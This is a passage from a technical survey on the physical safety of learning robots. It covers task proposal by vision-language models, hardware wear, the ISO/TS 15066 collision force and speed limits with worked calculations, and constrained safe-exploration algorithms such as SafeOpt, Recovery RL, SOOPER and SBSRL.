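These rules have no term for the harm a failure can cause. Under a curriculum that aims for 50% success, the robot should fail about half the time. That is acceptable when it is learning to pick up sponges, but not when it is learning to carry glasses. Designers would have to exclude dangerous tasks and tasks with fragile objects beforehand, or subtract an estimate of the damage from the score.

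### Task proposals on physical robots since AutoRT

Later systems differ mainly in how freely the model may propose tasks and in who carries them out. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024) has a vision-language model propose tasks for real robots, picks the one that adds the most variety and then uses the model to judge the result. FIND is much stricter, because its model can only select from a library of tasks that people wrote in advance, along with the conditions under which each task is possible. Fang and colleagues chose this design partly to keep tasks within what their policy can do, but it also lets someone check every task for danger before the robot starts. However, the robot can't discover tasks outside the library.

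In *RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new tasks and teleoperators carry them out. The software first picks the scenarios, objects and skills it has used least, to correct the model's tendency to propose the same few tasks. Three prompts then check whether the robot can physically do the task, whether the task is novel enough, and whether it uses only the available objects. When a task fails, operators explain why in their own words, and the system retrieves those lessons for later proposals. AutoRT's teleoperators also refused bad tasks, and Ahn and colleagues had suggested using such refusals to improve the proposals.

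The checks worked well for feasibility. The team generated 900 tasks with each method and had people attempt each task five times by teleoperation. They succeeded 99% of the time on *RoboGene*'s tasks, 95% on tasks written by people and 75% on tasks from GPT-4o without the checks. But a skilled operator can complete a dangerous task, and none of the three checks tests for danger. *FATE* (2026), which tests and repairs proposed tasks in simulation, warns that feasibility there does not guarantee safety in the real world.

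Other work uses training results to guide the proposals. In simulation, *GUILD* (2026) gives its model a ranking of earlier practice tasks by how much they improved performance on the robot's eventual task. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a similar shift, in which software agents direct data collection towards rare tasks and weaknesses that show up when robots run. These approaches give a system a better reason than novelty alone to choose an unusual task.

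The robot in Yin, Mei and colleagues' *PlayWorld* (2026) ran with the least supervision. A vision-language model proposed tasks for a robot arm at Princeton University, and a vision-language-action model carried them out for up to eight hours without a person, including overnight. The data was used to train a video model to predict what happens when a robot touches things, so failed attempts were useful too. With six hours of data each, a model trained on robot play predicted slips, collisions and missed grasps more accurately than one trained on human demonstrations.

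Yin and colleagues had the model vary its wording because small changes in an instruction can make the arm behave very differently. This helps in collecting varied data, but it is a problem for any safety filter that reads instructions, since a harmless sentence can lead to an unexpected movement. The team relied instead on limits on each joint and on the arm's workspace, and had the vision-language model watch for objects drifting out of reach so that the arm could bring them back.

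## Physical damage, injury and the limits built into the machine

A robot can strip its gears or hit someone's hand during a task that everyone considered safe. A filter on task proposals cannot prevent this, so protection has to come from limits on the robot's speed, force and reach. These limits matter more for a learning robot, because exploration produces movements that nobody planned and may repeat them for hours.

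### How exploration wears out a robot

Learning robots often explore by adding random noise to each motor command. If the noise at each step is independent, it may push a joint forwards and then, a tenth of a second later, backwards. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (Ibarz et al., 2021) warns that such noise makes movements jerky, which can damage gearboxes and cause severe wear in motors.

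Robots can also damage the objects they handle. The joystick that wore out under Javed and colleagues' game-playing robot is a commercial model that people use for long periods without trouble. The team traced the wear to the motors' factory settings, which made them jerk at every command. Gentler settings protected the joystick, but with them, when something held a motor back from its target, the current climbed until the motor locked up and someone had to restart it by hand. The torque-cutting reflex, which triggers at 1,200 milliamps, prevents this. Screws also worked loose, and a plastic part that connects a motor to the arm broke on one robot. After the repairs, the robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

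Motors can also overheat. Lupu and colleagues offer two versions of their ant robot, with parts costing about $2,200 or $500. They calculate that each knee of the cheaper version needs about 0.54 newton-metres of torque when the robot stands on two legs, but its motor can sustain only 0.28. In a stress test, the team held the joints still under a heavy load and kept commanding them to push down. One of the cheaper knee motors reached its 72°C limit and shut down after about half an hour, while the more expensive motors kept running. A kitchen robot that keeps pulling at a jammed drawer strains its motors in a similar way, and its cameras would not detect the heat.

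Walking robots can also fall. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes how Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to walk from scratch in about 400 episodes, or two hours of practice. People had to reset it whenever it fell or drifted too far. According to the paper, too many falls eventually damage the robot, so an algorithm that needs less practice also protects the hardware. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used the same type of robot, the reward also included a penalty for large joint accelerations.

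Learning times have since fallen. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes and 20,000 steps, compared with Minitaur's 160,000 steps, although the two robots differ. After five minutes it inched forward, and after ten it took large steps but could not yet keep its balance. After about 15 minutes it settled into a more cautious walk. The robot fell much less often on a fabric-covered surface than on hard ground, but its feet kept catching on the fabric. Padding a floor therefore protects the robot, but the robot then learns to walk on padding. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues trained a Minitaur on a soft mattress and a doormat as well as on flat ground. They name safety as one of the two main difficulties of learning on a robot.

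Published repair figures mostly come from small machines that researchers designed to be easy to fix. Lupu and colleagues repaired a broken leg on their ant robot within ten minutes and resumed. A missing screw may have put extra load on the leg. During development, the robot also fractured a hip cover and cracked several leg housings, and the team reinforced the printed parts each time. Building an ant takes two to five hours once the parts have arrived. The parts for Javed and colleagues' robot cost about $400, and the complete setup cost under $1,000.

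These figures are of little use for judging a full-size arm or a humanoid. Lupu and colleagues list long and costly repairs among the drawbacks of commercial robots, and Ibarz and colleagues mention costly repairs after falls and collisions. Downtime figures for large robots are rarely published, so it is hard for anyone outside the companies that run them to know how much of a fleet's time goes on maintenance.

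### Wear changes the robot while it learns

Wear also makes a robot slightly different from what it was when it collected its earlier data. Ibarz and colleagues found that finger wear reduced the performance of the best grasping policy from Levine and colleagues' project by a consistent 5% in as few as 800 grasps on one robot. At the pace of the QT-Opt arms, which averaged about 725 grasps an hour, 800 grasps would take little more than an hour. A walking policy can stop working altogether after a few weeks.

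Wear on a robot's fingers can mislead developers who compare policies. If they test the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the new one runs with fingers that are more worn. Ibarz and colleagues recommend side-by-side testing, which spreads the wear over both policies.

Continued learning can compensate for some damage. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), researchers buckled half of a soft robot's actuators or broke them with a bolt cutter halfway through each training run, and the robot still learned to balance almost as well as without the damage. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports a similar test on a simulated two-legged figure, in which halving the gear ratio of one random joint immediately lowered the reward. Within two minutes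 of simulated time, most measures were returning to their earlier values.

Adaptation can also hide a fault. A kitchen robot that learns to work around a loose wrist joint may keep clearing the counter until the joint fails while the robot is holding a full pan. Developers who look only at the success rate would have no warning, so they also need to monitor motor temperatures, currents and joint play.

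### Impact and clamping

Contact with a robot can hurt a person in two main ways. In an impact, the arm strikes a hand that is free to move away, and the force rises and falls in a fraction of a second. In clamping, the arm traps the hand against a surface such as a counter, and the force lasts as long as the arm keeps pushing.

The usual limits for both come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, adopted these limits unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). The force limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The specification allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than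 half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 newtons during the first half-second and 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, afterwards.

Engineers do not always agree on which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) notes that the specification defines clamping by whether the body part can move, but elsewhere describes an impact as short. Some guidance treats any contact as an impact if the person can withdraw within half a second. If a gripper pins a hand to the counter for 0.3 seconds, the limit could therefore be 140 newtons (as clamping) or 280 newtons (as an impact).

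### How fast an arm may hit a person

The specification converts a force limit into a speed limit by modeling the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses represent the robot and the body part, and the spring represents the tissue. Zanella and colleagues give the derivation step by step.

Suppose a robot with effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ towards a body part with mass $m_H$ that is at rest. The effective mass is the part of the arm's mass that takes part in the collision. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed $v_*$. Since momentum stays constant,

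$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the kinetic energy before the collision gives the energy in the spring:

$$\frac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \frac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)v_*^2 = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1/m_H + 1/m_R}$$

A spring with stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ stores energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within $F$:

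$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, print the constants for each part of the body. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload. An arm with 6 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram pan therefore counts as 4 kilograms. With these numbers,

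$$\mu = \frac{1}{1/0.6 + 1/4} \approx 0.52 \text{ kg}, \qquad v = \frac{140}{\sqrt{0.52 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 0.71 \text{ m/s}$$

With the short-contact limit of 280 newtons, the speed doubles to about 1.4 metres per second. The same calculation for other parts of the body, at the lower force limit and with the same arm, gives:

| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
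|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.46 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.16 |

The robot's weight has little effect on the speed limit for contact with a free hand, because the hand is light enough to move away. If the robot arm's effective mass rose from 4 to 20 kilograms, the limit for the hand would fall only from 0.71 to 0.67 metres per second, while the limit for the chest would fall from 0.46 to 0.24.

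A trapped hand cannot move away. Treating it as immovable is a rough approximation that makes $\mu$ equal to the full 4 kilograms of the arm. The arm then produces 140 newtons at only 0.26 metres per second, even if the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact.

In this model, the force peaks after $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\mu/k}$ seconds, which is about 4 milliseconds for the free hand. Neither a supervisor with an emergency stop nor a policy that chooses a new movement ten times a second can react in that time, so the arm's speed has to be low enough before it touches anyone.

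When an arm repeats a fixed path, engineers can work out which parts of the body it might hit and set its speed accordingly. An exploring arm may go anywhere its limits allow, so if a person leans over the counter to put the mugs back, the relevant speed limit may be the one for the face, which is less than a quarter of the limit for a hand.

### What the formula leaves out

Researchers disagree about whether the formula is too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the formula's speed limit "severely conservative". It argues that half the moving mass is often an overestimate of the effective mass, which depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and that real collisions are less severe than the model assumes. But Zanella and colleagues warn that ambiguities in the standards can lead engineers to underestimate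 hazards. The formula may be too strict for a smooth, padded arm that brushes a worker's shoulder and too lenient where its assumptions fail.

The pain measurements came from healthy adults, so they may not suit a toddler or a frail person in a home. The shape of the object also matters, because a blow does more damage when it lands on a small area, so the specification limits pressure as well as force. If a carried object touches the skin over 1 square millimetre instead of 1 square centimetre, the same force produces 100 times the pressure. The payload term includes a knife's weight but not its sharpness, and the formula has no term for the temperature of a pot of soup.

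Carried objects also move faster than the gripper when the wrist turns. If the kitchen robot rotates its wrist at 2 radians per second, the rim of a pan 30 centimetres away gains 0.6 metres per second. A speed limit that applies only to the gripper does not limit this added speed.

Humanoids and other robots that balance can fall on people. If a humanoid 1.3 metres tall and weighing 35 kilograms toppled stiffly, like a uniform rod, its head would reach the floor at about 6 metres per second and the fall would release about 220 joules. The short-contact limit for the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. A person would absorb only part of the energy, and a real humanoid might step or crouch to soften the fall, but a speed limit on the arms could not close a gap this large. An emergency stop can make things worse, because a two-legged robot collapses if its motors go limp, whereas many arms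 lock their brakes when they lose power.

The 2025 standard also treats safety as a property of an application, meaning a robot doing a particular job in a particular place. Zanella and colleagues explain that engineers can now design and validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot. This suits a robot that loads one machine all day, but the application keeps changing for a robot that picks new tasks and changes its policy every night, and it's hard to see how a single validation could cover it. Engineers can more easily validate the limits around the policy, if those limits stay the same.

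### What injury records show

Published injury statistics do not appear to separate out robots that were learning. Workplace records usually describe the victim, the machine and the event, but not whether the robot's software was changing at the time. Most of the recorded serious injuries and deaths involve conventional industrial arms, and many happened when a worker moved within range of the arm to repair or adjust it.

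That pattern matters for learning robots because people often enter their workspace to reset scenes, untangle cables and replace broken parts. Each visit puts a person within reach of a machine that may be about to move, so pausing the robot before every visit is a sensible rule.

Researchers who describe their breakages in detail, such as Lupu and colleagues and Javed and colleagues, mention no injuries. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because their robots are small. Even if someone had stood within reach throughout Javed and colleagues' 145 hours of main experiments, the absence of injuries would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 48 hours. A useful injury rate would require developers to report the hours people spend near learning robots, along with collisions and near misses.

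### Limits that hold whatever the policy commands

Testing in simulation does not remove the need for physical limits. Ibarz and colleagues write that policies that had passed every safety check in simulation still occasionally misbehaved on real robots, and that simple checks on self-collision, torque and acceleration then shut the robot down. A robot can also learn to avoid danger, but these checks don't depend on what it has learned.

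**Compliant control** makes an arm behave as if a spring connected its gripper to a target point. If an obstacle holds the gripper back, the arm pushes in proportion to the distance between them. SERL, an open-source software package for reinforcement learning on real arms, limits that distance. If the target can never be more than $\Delta$ away from the gripper, the steady push cannot exceed

$$F_{\max} = K\Delta$$

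where $K$ is the stiffness of the spring. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a maximum distance of 1 centimetre, the arm pushes with at most 10 newtons, plus a brief extra force from damping while the target moves. The policy can press a plug against the wrong part of a socket hundreds of times without breaking either.

This limits the robot's strength and reduces its accuracy. A push of 10 newtons may not open a stiff drawer, so the robot never succeeds and cannot learn the task. Raising the distance to 5 centimetres allows 50 newtons, but then the robot can press that hard by mistake. A soft arm also sags. If the controller doesn't account for a 500-gram jar in the gripper, the arm settles about 5 millimetres too low, which is enough to miss a narrow slot.

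Compliant control prevents clamping injuries better than impact injuries. By the formula above, a 4-kilogram arm that hits a hand at 1 metre per second produces a peak force of about 198 newtons, even if its motors can push with only 10 newtons. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond as though it were lighter, which would allow higher speeds. Reducing the effective mass from 4 to 2 kilograms raises the speed limit for the chest from 0.46 to 0.64 metres per second, but for the hand only from 0.71 to 0.75. The controller would also have to take effect within the few milliseconds before the force peaks.

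**Speed caps** limit the force of impacts. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, capped the speed of an industrial arm's gripper at 0.1 metres per second while it pushed a wooden block. With the 4-kilogram arm from the earlier example, a blow at that speed would put about 20 newtons on a hand and 40 on a face, both within the limits. A low cap also slows data collection. Moving 30 centimetres and back takes 6 seconds at 0.1 metres per second, compared with less than a second at 0.71, so 1,000 attempts take 100 minutes of movement instead of 14. A robot with a low cap also cannot learn tasks that require speed, such as catching a glass as it tips.

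Torque caps and force stops protect the motors and limit clamping, but they have a less obvious drawback: the robot does not do what the policy commanded. Ibarz and colleagues point out that when a force sensor stops the arm, the action appears to the learner to have had only part of its effect. If the robot's observations don't show the stop, the policy cannot distinguish a blocked movement from a bad one.

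Lin and colleagues avoided this by giving the policy information about force. The policy observed whether the force had passed 50 newtons and received a lower reward for each step above that limit. The controller also added a corrective movement based on the force reading. Without force and touch sensing, policies in simulation had learned to shove the block so that it slid to the target, or to roll it there. Both strategies depend on exact friction and can easily fail on a real table. The team trained in simulation and then tested each version ten times on the real arm, counting any collision as a failure. Force sensing improved the success rate, though ten attempts per version give only a rough measure of how much.

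**Action smoothing** reduces the wear that random noise causes. Ibarz and colleagues describe several methods, including filtering out rapid changes, drawing noise that varies gradually from one step to the next, and having the policy adjust a smooth, repeating leg movement instead of controlling each motor from scratch. They report that all work well but may need manual tuning or extra data. Filtering also adds a delay, and a policy that can only adjust an engineer's walking pattern is unlikely to discover a very different one.

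**Workspace bounds** keep the arm away from walls, shelves and people. In the Google grasping projects, the software rejected any candidate movement that would leave the space above the bin or exceed a joint limit. The method covers only what engineers have modelled, so it can't keep the arm away from a glass left in the bin. Ibarz and colleagues consider it right for picking things up in a fairly fixed setting, but too restrictive for many other tasks.

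Tight bounds can also make recovery harder. Lupu and colleagues limited the ant's knees to a range of 20 degrees in some experiments. The robot can keep walking after it rolls onto its back only if its knees can use their full range of 70 degrees in either direction. With the tighter limit, a person would presumably have to turn it over.

Fences prevent contact by keeping people out, which lets the arm move at full speed. Light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners need no physical barrier and slow or stop the robot when someone approaches. All of these safeguards reduce practice time if a person has to reset the scene. If an attempt lasts 20 seconds, and someone needs 30 seconds to enter, put the mugs back and leave, the arm can practise for at most 40% of the time. A robot behind a fence also gets no experience with people moving around it, as they would in a real kitchen.

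## Safe exploration: algorithms that limit dangerous trial and error

Safe exploration algorithms estimate how much harm an attempt might cause and restrict what a learning robot may try. They address dangers that depend on the task, which fixed limits on speed, force and reach can miss. For example, a push that a sponge absorbs can topple a wine glass. The estimates can be wrong, and the guarantees that researchers prove for these algorithms hold only under assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

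### Rewards, costs and budgets

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from the reward, so the designer does not have to set a penalty that outweighs the benefit of speed. After each action, the robot receives a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t$, which might be 1 when it breaks something and 0 otherwise. The aim is the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

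$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le d$$

The robot can no longer make up for breaking more glasses by working faster. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) consider this an advantage in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, because a robot then cannot earn a high reward through harmful behaviour.

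The budget limits only the average cost, so it allows rare, severe harm. Suppose chipping a plate is assigned a cost of 1, scalding a person is assigned a cost of 1,000, and the budget is 1 per episode, ignoring the discount. A policy that chips one plate in every episode meets the budget exactly, and so does a policy that scalds someone once every 1,000 episodes and otherwise does no damage.

Discounting also makes late accidents count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a glass that breaks at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the discounted cost, so a policy that breaks one glass that late in every episode would satisfy a budget of 0.1.

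Many standard algorithms meet the budget only at the end of training. They multiply the cost by an adjustable weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight whenever the measured cost exceeds the budget, so the weight becomes large enough only after the robot has gone over it. Suppose a robot breaks a glass in 30% of its first 200 training episodes, 5% of the next 300 and none of the last 500. It has broken about 75 glasses by the end of training, even though its final policy passes every test.

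Safe exploration therefore sets a stricter condition. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the policy used in each training episode to keep its expected cost within the budget, even though nobody yet knows exactly how the robot and its surroundings behave. A single episode may still exceed the budget.

### Testing only settings that look safe

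One way to meet this condition is to test a setting only if a pessimistic estimate of its result is acceptable. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied this approach to a four-rotor drone. A drone's controller contains a few numbers that determine how strongly it reacts when the drone drifts off course, and engineers usually tune them by hand. Automatic tuning methods often begin with settings far from the original because those provide the most information, but such settings can make a drone unstable. The researchers instead used SafeOpt, then a recent algorithm that nobody had yet applied to controller tuning.

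SafeOpt needs a score for each flight, such as how closely the drone follows its path, and a minimum acceptable score $J_{\min}$. It works as follows:

1. The drone flies with a setting that is already known to be safe, even if it performs poorly.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the scores so far to predict the score $\mu(a)$ of every other setting $a$, along with a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. The standard deviation is small near settings the drone has flown and grows with distance from them.
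3. The software keeps only the settings whose pessimistic score is high enough: $\mu(a) - 2\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min}$.
4. From these, it selects settings that might be the best so far or whose test might show that further settings are safe. It picks the one with the most uncertain score.
5. The drone flies with that setting, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Suppose the minimum score is 50, and the software calculates a pessimistic score for each setting by subtracting two standard deviations from the predicted score. It may test a setting with a predicted score of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, because the pessimistic score is 60. It rejects a setting with a predicted score of 90 and a standard deviation of 25, because the pessimistic score is 40. If tests of nearby settings cut that standard deviation to 12 and the prediction stays at 90, the pessimistic score rises to 66 and the software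 may test the setting.

The drone learned its settings without a failure in the experiments, but the method is safe only with high probability. If the model is right, a setting whose pessimistic score is exactly 50 has about a 2.3% chance of a true score below 50. If 30 flights used such borderline settings, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe setting would be about 50%. Most flights should have more margin, although Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set.

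The score also has to reflect the danger. Berkenkamp and colleagues reason that an unstable drone will score badly if the flight is long enough. However, a stable drone can score well by following its path perfectly and still pass too close to someone's head.

According to Wendl and colleagues, methods like SafeOpt work only when there are few parameters to tune. An engineer could use such a method to tune the stiffness and speed of a kitchen arm, but not to tune a vision-language-action model with millions of parameters.

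### Safety critics and recovery policies

A different approach judges each action as the robot is about to take it. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation, such as a collision. If $c_t$ is 1 when a violation happens, and a violation ends the episode, the critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\, Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

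where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and scene. The risk of an action is therefore the chance of an immediate violation plus the discounted risk of what follows.

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies and a critic that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation. The critic trains on recorded violations before the robot starts learning the task. A task policy then learns only to maximize reward. When the task policy's next action is too likely to end in a violation, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to safety.

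The discount factor and the handover threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a certain violation 23 steps away has a risk of about 0.31. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over then, 2.3 seconds before the accident if the robot moves ten times a second. A lower threshold makes it take over earlier but interrupts more of the attempts from which the robot could learn. A threshold of 0.3 also allows an action with a 10% chance of immediately breaking a glass, if nothing dangerous would follow.

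The recovery policy must also be able to return the robot to a safe state. Backing away works when an arm is approaching a full glass, but not after it has tipped the glass.

### Learning about danger without causing it

A safety critic has to be trained on examples of danger, which the robot is supposed to avoid producing. Engineers can stage some by knocking plastic cups off a table, driving the arm into padded obstacles or generating collisions in simulation. A critic trained on falling plastic cups might recognise the danger to a wine glass at the edge of a counter, but it is less likely to recognise the danger of a pan handle sticking out over the floor, where a child could pull it down.

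Another option is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks to predict what will happen next and measure how much their predictions disagree. They add this disagreement to the estimated safety penalty, so a situation unlike anything in the data gets a high penalty even if nobody has recorded an accident there. The method fails when all the networks make the same wrong prediction. For example, if every cup in their data was empty, they might all wrongly predict that a full cup will move with the gripper.

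Robots can also use physics to predict danger. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* describes legged robots that switch to a recovery policy when the learning policy violates a safety constraint. The software then predicts the robot's future states and returns control to the learning policy only if all of them are safe. The prediction doesn't rely on a neural network, which might fail in new conditions, and the robot can still explore close to the limit, which helps it learn a robust policy. Predicting a fall mostly requires a model of the robot's own body, so the method would be harder to apply to spills, where the liquid must be modeled too.

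A policy can also learn to exploit a safety critic's mistakes during training. As and colleagues found a downward spiral of this kind with estimates of reward. They did not study safety critics, but the same mechanism could apply. If a critic wrongly rates a fast swing past the glasses as safe, and the swing saves time, the task policy will learn to use it. The recovery policy will not intervene, because it depends on the same estimate.

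### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues start with a complete policy that is safe but slow or clumsy, which they call a prior. It can come from simulation or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy explore for as long as the prior could still finish the episode within the budget. At each step, it allows the new policy's action only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\tau} c_\tau}_{\text{cost so far}} \;+\; \gamma^{t} \underbrace{Q_c(s_t, a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic cost from here}} \;<\; d$$

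where $Q_c$ estimates the cost of taking this action and then following the prior, with the extra charge for uncertainty. Otherwise the prior takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 4, and discounting is negligible. If the pessimistic estimate for reaching across the counter is 5, the total is 9 and the robot may try it. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the robot falls back on the prior, which might drive it round the counter instead. As the robot gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks, so the same reach may later be allowed.

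The new policy trains inside the learned model of the world, so it can make mistakes there. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the policy then receives only a cautious estimate of what the prior would have earned. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior when it can do better safely. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending, costs in two simulated tasks stayed high. When they kept it, the prior took over less and less often.

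The prior also speeds up learning. In one simulated navigation task, the robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one SOOPER's prior was trained on. SOOPER learned much faster than a method whose fallback was simply to brake. Braking kept costs within the budget, but the robot learned nothing from it about how to reach the goal. Policies trained from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even with one of these fallbacks to protect them.

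Adding a penalty for uncertainty can make a robot too cautious. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, instead draws multiple models of the world, all consistent with the data, and requires the policy to stay within a slightly stricter safety limit in every one. In a kitchen, the models might differ in how slippery the plates are, and the robot could try a grip only if it was acceptable in all of them.

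SBSRL also requires each new policy to visit situations uncertain enough for the robot to learn from. Exploration stops when no policy within the budget can do this. Many curricula that choose practice tasks lack such a stopping rule.

### Violations in simulation

SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on five simulated tasks, including navigating around obstacles and making a humanoid figure walk. The comparison methods, two of them standard algorithms without guarantees during learning, sometimes exceeded it. SOOPER also stayed within the budget with random errors of up to 0.25 added to motor commands that range from −1 to 1.

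However, Wendl and colleagues averaged each cost over a batch of 128 episodes, so their results do not show how many individual episodes exceeded the limit. A single episode with a cost of 1,000 would raise the batch average by less than 8.

Vignola and colleagues also measured the worst of five test episodes after each round of learning. They tried three ways of sampling the models in two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. With two of the methods, the robot stayed within the budget in both tasks. With the third, it stayed within the budget on the pendulum but exceeded it slightly on the cart, where the worst excess averaged 0.025 on a budget of 1.5. When the team instead applied the budget only to the average prediction, the robot exceeded it in both tasks.

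### Violations on hardware

Evidence from physical robots is much thinner, and the teams report violations in different ways:

| Study | Physical test | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Tuning a drone's controller | No failures |
| *Recovery RL* | Avoiding obstacles using camera images | Three times better trade-off between successes and violations than the next best method |
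| Wendl and colleagues | Driving a model race car around three tyres: five runs with a prior from simulation and five with one from recorded data | Average cost within the budget |
| Vignola and colleagues | Driving the same kind of car to a goal behind tyres: three runs of 75 episodes | Average cost within a budget that allows minor contact |

Only the drone result is a count. *Recovery RL* reports a ratio of successes to violations, which was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated tasks. A robot with 300 successes and 100 violations has the same ratio as one with 30 successes and 10 violations, but it has had ten times as many accidents.

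The race car's cost depends on its kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, so a gentle touch adds less cost than a crash. With its prior from simulation, SOOPER roughly doubled the car's reward while keeping the average cost within the budget. SBSRL also improved on its prior, and a version of it that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. These averages do not show how often the car touched a tyre or how hard the worst collision was.

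Two race-car studies with the same setup are a narrow basis for claims about robots in general. ETH Zurich's Andreas Krause co-authored three of the four hardware studies in the table, so tests by other groups would add a lot. Even if none of the 225 episodes in the SBSRL runs had included a serious crash, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.3% per episode.

### Whether the assumptions hold in a kitchen

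The proofs for SOOPER and SBSRL depend on assumptions that a race track satisfies much better than a kitchen does.

Both proofs assume smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar results. Contact breaks this assumption. A gripper that passes a millimetre from a glass leaves it still, but moving two millimetres closer at half a metre per second sets the glass moving almost at once. A designer could assume much less smoothness, but then the pessimistic estimates would rule out most movements near a glass.

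The proofs also assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the designer knows how far the initial model can be from reality. Wendl and colleagues relaxed the bell-curve assumption in simulation without losing safety. But a child running into the kitchen is a different kind of event from a small random error in a motor command, and the model would have to include people to predict the harm.

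It is easier to assume that a starting policy is safe than to verify it. In experiments by As and colleagues, one walking policy for a four-legged robot was trained in 128 simulated worlds with varied physics and another in 8,192. The policies performed similarly in simulation, but the one from 128 worlds was less stable on the real robot. A developer who tested only in simulation would have accepted either as a safe starting policy. The starting policy must also be safe wherever it might take over. In a kitchen, this includes taking over while the arm is pouring boiling water, when stopping would leave the kettle tilted.

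The least realistic assumption for a kitchen may be that sensors can measure the cost. In the car experiments, a motion-capture system tracked the car precisely enough to calculate the energy of each collision. A kitchen robot could use a force sensor, as Lin and colleagues did with a 50-newton threshold. The sensor would detect a hard push against the counter, but not a hairline crack in a plate, a knife left within a child's reach or raw chicken on a clean board. The algorithm would assign each of these zero cost and classify the episode as safe.

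Even when the assumptions hold, the theory can be too demanding to use. SBSRL's proof requires one of its models to match reality everywhere to within $\zeta$, and reduces the budget by

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta \sqrt{n}\, \frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $n$ is the number of variables that describe the state, $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances. Take seven variables, as for the race car, with 250 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and disturbances of 0.01. To keep the reduction to 1, a model would have to be accurate to about 0.00000006 everywhere. The number of models that the proof requires also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

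Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their main simulations and five neural networks on the car. They state that their proofs do not cover the neural version or the sampling method used in the main simulations. The theory explains why checking several models should help, but confidence in the real car's safety has to rest on the experiments.

The experiments by As and colleagues suggest that faster learning can also reduce harm, although their method has no safety constraint. Reusing data from a few earlier runs on the same robot made learning markedly faster on all three of their robots. A robot that learns faster needs fewer attempts, so it has fewer chances to break something.

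### From one episode to a whole fleet

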